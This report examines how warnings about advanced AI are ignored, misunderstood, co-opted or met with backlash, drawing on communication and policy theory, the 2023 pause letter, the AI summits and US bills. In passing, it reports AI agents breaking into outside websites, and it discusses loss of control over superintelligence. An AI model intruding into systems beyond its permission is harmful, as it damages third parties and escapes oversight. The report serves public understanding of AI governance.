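# How Arguments for Caution About Advanced AI Are Ignored, Misunderstood and Co-opted

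## What a warning about AI asks for, and what can happen to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, programming or planning. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems. They are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Since the 2010s, a growing number of researchers, authors and campaigners have argued in public that such systems could end human life, and that the world should test and regulate them, or slow or stop their development. These arguments are called warnings, or arguments for caution, in this report.

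Many AI researchers share the worry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. But many respected researchers think the chance is much smaller, and a few think it is close to nil, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Who is right matters a great deal, but it doesn't determine what effect a public warning has, because a true warning can speed up the thing it describes and a false one can lead to sensible safety rules.

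### The four premises

A typical warning has four parts: AI will be very powerful (capability), it will come soon (timing), it will be hard to control (danger), and people must therefore restrain it (remedy). The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a compact example. Writing for its organisers in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) describes machines that would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, reports that leading experts expect them in less than ten years, and says that nobody knows how to control them. The statement itself calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely.

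The remedy follows from the other three premises only if one also believes that restraint would work, meaning that companies and governments would comply and rivals would not simply carry on. In a hostile essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) breaks the case into six premises, all about capability, timing or danger, and argues that slowing AI down would not help even if all six were true.

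Partial uptake happens when an audience accepts some of the four premises and drops the others. Suppose a defence minister hears that superintelligence could arrive within ten years and would outperform every human expert. The minister assumes engineers will solve the control problem and thinks the proposed ban is naive. Believing that some country will soon be the first to have a very powerful technology, the minister orders a national programme to build it. The minister has acted on the warning by doing the opposite of what its author wanted. Landau-Taylor argues that software entrepreneurs reasoned much like this in the 2010s and that governments will do so next.

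Some people also accept the danger and build the technology anyway. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), who campaigns against building superintelligence, describes heads of AI companies who grant that they have a sizable chance of destroying humanity, say they cannot stop the race, and conclude that they should take part more safely than their competitors. They accept the warning except for its remedy. The danger even strengthens their case for building, because the more dangerous a technology is, the more it matters who gets it first.

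### The main warnings, 2014 to 2026

- July 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and that its makers might get only one chance to set them right.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
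- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence, with company heads among its signatories, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute released the superintelligence statement, which went on to gather almost 65,000 signatures.
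- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning, and within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

These warnings propose different remedies. The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, and the October 2025 statement called for a ban with no end date. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 called only for the risk to be made a priority, which left readers to supply their own policy.

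### Ignoring, misunderstanding, co-optation and backlash

Partial uptake describes what an audience kept. It leaves open why the rest fell away, and the answer decides how to sort a case.

A warning is ignored when people with the power to act know of it and do nothing that it asks. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported in early September 2026 that the US Senate was away until the middle of the month while news came in of AI agents breaking into outside websites. A recess is weak evidence that a warning is being ignored, since officials need time to respond. A legislature can also ignore a warning that some of its members act on. In the same week, a senator and a representative announced a bill to ban superintelligence. One reason people ignore a warning is that they distrust whoever gives it. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, points out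 that companies that warn about their own product invite the suspicion that the warning is marketing.

A warning is misunderstood when part of its meaning is lost without anyone intending it. The letter of March 2023 said that it did not seek a pause on AI development in general, and nine days later its organisers were explaining this again in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Retellings can also leave out the remedy a warning proposes. The headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) faulted Coxon for failing to answer what anyone should do. Yet the sixth of his seven posts, quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), gave at least a thin answer by suggesting a temporary ban on improving what the models can do.

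Co-optation is the use of an argument, or its vocabulary, for a purpose that its authors oppose or did not intend. Landau-Taylor says that people worried about extinction called their field "AI safety", lost the name to groups with smaller concerns such as biased chatbots, moved to "AI alignment", and lost that too. He says the newcomers wanted the intellectual authority attached to the words. But "safety" is an ordinary word, and people worried about harmful chatbots may have used it because it fitted, which would make this ordinary drift of meaning rather than co-optation. Only evidence of the newcomers' motives could settle which explanation is right.

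A defence minister who never grasped that the technology might be uncontrollable has misunderstood the warning. One who did grasp it, and quoted the frightening parts to win a bigger budget, has co-opted it. A minister who understood every premise, judged that a ban could not hold, and said so has disagreed, and disagreement belongs under none of the four headings. Advocates who count every rejection as a misreading will overestimate what better wording could achieve.

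Backlash is opposition that a message sets off. Existing opposition counts only if the warning made it larger, more active or better organised. A week after Coxon resigned, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, granted that the fear seemed heartfelt but presented the announcement as part of an orchestrated campaign by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. The essay is a fair example of backlash because Goertzel was responding to that warning and targeting the people behind it, though one essay by a long-standing critic is a small backlash.

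### How the same facts support opposite conclusions

Communication researchers use the term "framing" to describe how an issue can change between author and audience. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In his example, American reporters using the Cold War frame identified foreign civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the source, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side. A counter-frame is a rival presentation meant to weaken the first. The table pairs a warning about AI with its most common counter-frame.

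| Part of the frame | A warning about AI | The race with a rival country |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Nobody can control superintelligence | The rival gets it first |
| Cause | Companies competing with one another | The rival's ambition, and delay at home |
| Judgement | The companies are gambling with everyone's lives | Holding back is irresponsible |
| Remedy | Slow down or stop | Build faster |

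The arguments in both columns assume that AI will be powerful and will arrive soon, so a speech that makes those two premises more believable strengthens both.

Wording alone can reverse people's preferences. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, and the second as offering a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When they described the first programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

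What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first and war probably later. Negotiation wasn't seen as a respectable option, so it got little coverage and won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A proposal to halt AI could fail in the same way, without anyone arguing against it.

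Framing explains how an audience can come away with a different message. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked more broadly why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody planned. He gave five reasons. People lack knowledge. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so badly that they disregard later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They act on basic values that forbid them to weigh consequences. And a public prediction becomes part of the situation, which changes the events it predicted.

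All five can apply to someone who issues a warning, but the last is the most relevant. Merton's example was Karl Marx, who predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers to organise and so bargain for better terms, which slowed the decline Marx had predicted. A forecast of superintelligence can likewise lead governments to take precautions that may later make the forecast look foolish. It can also attract money and talent that help it come true.

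### Why effects are hard to attribute, and what counts as evidence

Merton also named two difficulties in studying such effects. The first is showing that the act caused the consequence. The second is knowing the actor's purpose, since people change their account of their motives afterwards, like a rider who falls off a horse and says he was simply dismounting.

Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* records a remark by the physicist Michael Nielsen that many of the most talented people he knew who were building AGI had become interested partly through arguments about its dangers, and that this had probably sped up the work. The grantmaker Alexander Berger passed the idea on, but added that Nielsen was not necessarily right and that faster progress was not clearly bad. It is also hard to tell how much difference the arguments made. The same people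 might have joined for the pay or the science once the technology began to work, and if one founder had stayed away, another might have started a similar company a year later.

Nearly identical warnings can have very different effects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views in a few days, with an almost identical resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to public anger about data centres and a chain reaction of people copying one another. Paddo attributes the post's reach to the senior staff who confirmed what Coxon had written. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points to the year's AI breakthroughs and a hacking incident, which had already made outsiders uneasy. All three explanations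 fit, and a single event is not enough to tell which is right.

Critics choose the cases that suit them. Landau-Taylor starts from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders or funders had ties to the people giving the warnings, and concludes that those people brought about what they feared. A fair count would include everyone who heard the same arguments and held back, but nobody records the companies that were never started. Landau-Taylor also doubts that AGI is near and dislikes the proposed regulation, so it is convenient to conclude that the advocates of caution defeated themselves.

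Advocates have supporters and donors to impress. In Hardin's announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll released with the announcement found that 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, and the 95% appears to be everyone else, whatever they thought. In the same poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Advocates and their critics both gain if the public believes that warnings are powerful, because the advocates look effective and the critics appear to face a formidable opponent.

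Documents from the time, such as letters, emails and founding papers, can show that a person knew of a warning and what he or she made of it before the outcome was known. They can also test claims about motives. Alexander points out that company heads accused of inventing the danger to raise their share prices gave the same warnings before they had companies. If dated documents confirm this, the share price was not the original motive, though a company may since have found the warning useful. Later recollections are weaker evidence, because by then everyone involved knows the outcome.

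Pollsters can measure a change in opinion by asking comparable samples the same question before and after a warning. The survey released with the superintelligence statement measured opinion only once, so it cannot show that any warning changed anyone's mind. Other events between two polls can also change opinion, so it is better to keep the gap short.

Randomised experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the words. Researchers assign people by lot to read different versions of a message, as Kahneman and Tversky did with the disease, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The setting is artificial, however, because participants usually read one message once, with no opponent replying. Entman adds that anyone who claims audiences turn a message against its main meaning must show that real audiences do so, and not because of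 a leading interview or one dominant voice in a discussion group. Experiments also can't test some of the largest claims, because nobody can assign presidents or company founders by lot to hear a warning or not. Evidence for those claims has to come mostly from documents.

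## How warnings are ignored

A warning about AI can fail at several points. Officials have to hear it, believe it and rank it above other demands on their time. Someone has to have worked out a remedy detailed enough to put into law. The people with the authority to adopt that remedy must still want to when the vote comes. A failure at any of these points looks the same from outside, because nothing happens. Two theories from American political science help identify where a warning failed.

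### Why attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, a problem alarms some experts, but the public hardly notices. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which is also euphorically confident that society can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

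Downs thought the problems most likely to go through this cycle had three features: most people do not suffer from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from their causes, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. The danger from superintelligence has the first two. Nobody has yet suffered from superintelligence, and many people invest in the companies building it or use their products. It lacks the third, because new models and hacking incidents keep the subject exciting, so attention to AI may revive more often than attention to poverty or bad public transport did.

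During the quiet periods people may be as worried as before, but the issue's salience, the weight they give it when they vote or set priorities, falls. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls on the environment, Downs's example, and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems Americans named as the biggest, while support for environmental protection held up. When the polling firm Roper Starch asked people in January 1996 which problems troubled them most, 12% chose pollution and 47% chose crime, according to Resources for the Future's *Public opinion on the environment*.

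Polls on AI showed a similar gap before the surge of interest in September 2026. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Yet hardly anyone mentioned AI when Gallup asked an open-ended question that year about the country's most important problem. People answering the first question were prompted to think about AI and could favour caution without giving up anything else they wanted. To answer the second, they had to weigh AI against prices, immigration and every other problem. A politician can safely neglect a view that 80% of voters hold if almost none of them will base their vote on it.

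The cycle can still have lasting effects, because new government bodies often outlast the alarm that led to them. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Activity in each policy area peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Part of that rise may reflect the overall growth of the federal government, and a reorganised agency does not always follow a new policy.

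### Why concern needs a remedy that is ready

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in 1984 why governments act on some problems and leave others alone. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon described three separate streams. In the first, attention shifts abruptly from problem to problem. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often over years and before anyone wants them. In the third, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. Major change happens only when all three meet during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

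Advocates need to have a solution ready before a problem gets attention, because preparing one takes longer than the attention lasts. Specialists also "soften" proposals in advance, trimming them until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable to elected officials. A proposal to halt AI development is hard to soften, because trimming it to make it more affordable and acceptable soon turns it into something less than a halt.

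Researchers have applied Kingdon's account hundreds of times, but critics complain that they define its terms inconsistently, according to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Researchers can also easily explain any failure afterwards by saying that the streams did not meet. The account is more useful when it prompts a specific question, such as whether anyone had drafted a remedy by the day attention peaked.

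### The pause letter of March 2023

The six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would have covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The organisers wanted outsiders to be able to verify it and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also called for measures that would take longer: regulators for AI, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, watermarks, legal liability and public money for safety research.

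More than 30,000 people eventually signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, but two months after its release all three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not call for a halt to any of their work.

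No leading lab announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December unveiled it as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July and Meta released Llama 2, but neither model was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so these releases don't show that either company went against the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to pause, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk set up an AI company, xAI, in the month the letter came out, and it released its first chatbot in November.

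Many in the industry accepted some of the warning but rejected the remedy. In November 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* collected executives' reasons. The head of one cybersecurity company said that if one developer paused, another would carry on, perhaps at greater risk. OpenAI said the same month that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. That is a real limit, but it applies only to deployment, so a company could keep developing such systems.

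The letter's other proposals fared better. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023. In July seven American companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. ChatGPT had alarmed officials before the letter appeared, so they might have done all this without the letter. Still, the difference between the two halves of the letter is what we would expect from Kingdon's account. Governments knew how to fund a taskforce or request a test, but no agency was ready to determine which training runs exceeded GPT-4, and none had clear power to stop them.

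### The summits, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

The first global summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Safety lost its place on the agenda of later summits, as their names and texts show.

| Meeting | Name | Main text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
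| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Put safety beside innovation and inclusivity | Ten countries and the EU; 16 companies signed separate safety pledges |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Spreading AI's benefits, with security and trust as one of seven themes | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China |
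| Paris, November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Testing, accountability and alerts about incidents | Six countries and ten companies at first, without the US or China |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the AI summits as moving from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption. Among the hosts, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology. At Paris in 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's statement, but Britain did so partly because its government thought the text said too little about national security, so a refusal to sign can mean that a government wanted more caution.

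The decline was also less complete than the titles suggest. At Seoul, the companies had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit explaining how they would handle severe risks. CSIS sees a consensus forming around that requirement, and California and New York have since put versions of it into law. The Bletchley declaration had committed its signatories to little. They agreed on a description of a problem, which is easier than agreeing on a remedy.

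Safety returned to the title in November 2026, when President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mentions loss of control, commits developers to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, and promises confidential channels for whistleblowers, but it sets no deadline for any of this. Developers' commitment to support independent testing is qualified twice in one sentence, by "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and by "as appropriate". The signatories recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing reports of serious incidents.

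The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) at first listed six countries and ten companies. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was missing from the Dutch list. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary joined the discussion but did not sign, that Google and Meta did not sign either, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

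Seven weeks earlier, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The Paris Call acknowledges that appeal but calls for less. One likely reason is that its signatories include companies, which would have been slow to accept compulsory tests. France got several leading developers to sign but gave up some of what the other governments had wanted from them.

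### Congress, from the Insight Forums to three bills

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate's Democratic majority, held nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The guests at the first included Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand. A later forum had "doomsday scenarios" in its title.

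In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published conclusions urging Congress to gradually raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year. They left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) found few concrete recommendations apart from the investment, which industry always likes. Dozens of bills had stalled, and Arnold and Toner suspected that members were more interested in looking active than in legislating. They also thought that technology lobbyists, caught off guard by ChatGPT, had since pulled ahead of those who wanted regulation. The guests who raised their hands in September had not committed to any particular rule, so they could still oppose each proposal that followed.

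The next opening followed Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the model's hacking abilities as unprecedented and reports that the Trump administration, which had dismissed security worries about AI for months, then changed course. A bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, only seven weeks after the draft it was based on (*Congress moves at tech pace*). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senator Adam Schiff wrote that month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years and doubted that everyone in Congress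 had.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that stood out by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original Republican co-leader has not formally joined the new version.
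- **The MONITOR Act**, from Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

The last of these comes closest to the 2023 letter's concern with pace. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs released the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The proposal has one Republican backer. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three is law, and sponsors must reintroduce their bills after this Congress ends in early January.

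The White House has moved faster. In October it created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Outside audits were among the pause letter's proposals three years and nine months before that deadline.

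### Ignored, delayed or outvoted

Governments have acted on some of the warnings. Britain turned its AI taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. European legislators, who had begun their AI Act before ChatGPT existed, added duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, the makers of the most powerful ones have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. All of these measures let development continue, so governments have adopted the less demanding remedies but not a halt.

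The American institute also shows that a body can outlast the alarm that led to its creation. In June 2025 the Trump administration took "safety" out of its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre survived this change, which advocates could fairly have read as a defeat, and the SAFE AI Act would give it the power to limit the growth of capabilities.

Some warnings have been heard and rejected, which leaves different evidence from neglect, such as a vote, a veto or a stated reason. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that both houses of the legislature had passed. Calls for caution can also win votes, as in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This protected existing state rules but created no new ones.

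Bills that never reach a vote are harder to classify. Cairney and Zahariadis point to older studies of how powerful groups keep disputes off the agenda, for instance by crowding them out with smaller issues. A bill may die in committee because members weren't interested or because a lobbyist persuaded the chair to leave it there. Committee calendars don't show the reason, though lobbying disclosures and members' own accounts sometimes do. Advocates need to know which reason applies because publicity can help a bill that members have overlooked, while a bill that a determined chair opposes may need a compromise or a different chair.

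## How warnings are misunderstood

Most people who hear that AI might be dangerous have not read the letter or book that made the case. They heard a shortened version from a friend, a headline or a politician. They may also understand words such as "safety" and "alignment" differently from the author.

### What retelling removes

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, measured how information about a risk changes as people pass it on by word of mouth. They set up 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles for and against triclosan, an antibacterial chemical unfamiliar to all participants. That person then discussed it freely with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of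 information.

Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 survived the next retelling and only three reached the end, all distorted. People added seven new pieces along the way, and two of those lasted. After the first two conversations, each piece had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing at every retelling, so roughly a third of the pieces that got that far would survive five more. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

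According to the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the alarming statements remained by the tenth person, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and people who thought it was safe tended to drop the alarming ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they had heard. Moussaïd and colleagues expressed this as a formula:

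new judgement = old judgement + *s* × (tone of the message − old judgement)

Judgements run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). Tone is the share of alarming statements among those that took a side. The strength of the influence, *s*, was about 0.45. Someone who started at 0.5 and heard a message that was 90% alarming would move to about 0.68.

The researchers did not report directly comparing the last person's judgement with the first person's. Final judgements varied widely because people had started with different views. In computer simulations based on the formula, the original message eventually stopped mattering. A balanced message sent down a simulated chain of worried people became alarming, and the people ended up as worried as they had started.

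If warnings about AI spread this way, someone several conversations away from the author would pick up the fear but few of the reasons, and probably wouldn't know what the author wanted done. People who already thought AI harmless would make the same warning milder as they passed it on. But triclosan was new to the participants, whereas most people already have opinions about AI. People who hear about an open letter can also look it up, while participants further down the chain couldn't look up the six articles.

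### Who relays a risk, and what they change

Organisations outside the laboratory also pass on warnings. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why the public is sometimes alarmed by risks that experts consider minor, yet takes little notice of serious ones such as smoking or radon gas in houses. They described a series of "stations" that receive information about a risk, strengthen some of it, weaken the rest and send on the new version.

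| Who relays the risk | What they may remove | What they may add |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and public agencies | Dangers they chose not to study | Authority, or doubt if experts disagree in public |
| News media | Common and undramatic risks | Repetition, drama and vivid images |
| Campaigners and politicians | Middle positions, as views polarise | An ideological explanation |
| Friends and colleagues | Facts that conflict with the group's views | Rumour, and a sense that others agree |

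Experts themselves can leave out part of a warning. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a pesticide called EDB, which was also present in leaded petrol. People were worried about their food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, though it knew that petrol emissions were a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about contamination in food and water but not in the air.

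An experiment on health advice, reported in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, gives some direct evidence that media coverage affects how dangerous people think AI is. Participants who saw coverage stressing the risks of generative AI rated it as more dangerous than those who saw coverage stressing its benefits.

An event can also lead people to conclusions that nobody has stated. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that when officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public concludes that managers are hiding the risk and cannot be trusted. Some of the best-known warnings about AI have come from employees who resigned, and readers may remember the employees' distrust of the company better than their argument about superintelligence.

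The effects then spread to things that the warning wasn't about. Kasperson and colleagues thought that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant might have made Americans more nervous about chemical factories and genetic engineering. They also described Switzerland's recall of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. French producers of the same cheese celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. An AI company could likewise be wrong to expect a warning to hurt only its rivals.

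Reactions to an accident can increase the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

Kasperson and colleagues called their work a framework, not a finished theory. The framework is hard to prove wrong because any reaction can count as either strengthening or weakening. An article from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the question of whether "amplification" means that a risk has become louder or that it has become greater. This matters for AI because calling public fear exaggerated requires knowing how large the risk is, and experts disagree widely about that.

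### How "safety" came to mean several things

Kasperson and colleagues noted that the same term can mean different things to different groups. People worried about extinction used "AI safety" to mean keeping a powerful system under human control. As these tools spread, companies and journalists also used it to mean preventing chatbots from producing hate speech, false information or instructions for crimes. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* defined safety as protection against cyberattacks and chatbot misinformation, together with the study of AI's effects on society, but did not include loss of control.

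Landau-Taylor complains that other causes took over the name. Yudkowsky tried to solve the problem with "AI Notkilleveryoneism", a term that nobody could borrow for a smaller concern, but few of the people he meant it for adopted it. Landau-Taylor adds that the only label the public widely understands is "AI doomers", which their opponents invented.

But the other causes had older claims. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school had been using a computer program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. That was long before anyone was campaigning about superintelligence, and engineers had been applying the word "safety" to machines for even longer.

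Some people who work on discrimination by computers make the opposite complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated decisions, Müller and Spielkamp argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms people already suffer. They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the common practice of ranking them by multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, which produces a result that outweighs any injustice today. This objection is weaker against warnings of nearer danger. The organisers of the October 2025 superintelligence statement expected the danger within ten years, so anyone who believes their forecast has reason to worry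 about people who are already alive.

Once "safety" covered bias and offensive speech, it became part of the political fight over them. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. His order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures because its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Developers had often presented their work against bias as part of making AI safe, but Trump was now calling some of it a defect.

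The word "safety" doesn't appear in the order. Trump did call diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI", but "existential threat" is a common phrase, and he may not have taken it from warnings about extinction. Still, advocates who ask Republican officials for safety rules may now have to explain first that the rules have nothing to do with "woke AI".

In 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used the term "AI safety" in yet another way. He wrote that the real threat to it was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

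### Why two governments dropped the word

In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the "AI Security Institute", four months before the United States also took "safety" out of its institute's name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the government was partly correcting a misunderstanding that the old name had encouraged.

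The institute had not given up on loss of control, though its new name could suggest that it had, because "security" usually refers to protection against hostile people. Ten days after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July the institute launched an international coalition to fund research on alignment. The AI Now Institute raised a different worry in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). The British institute was going to work with the defence ministry's scientists, and AI Now warned that advanced models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

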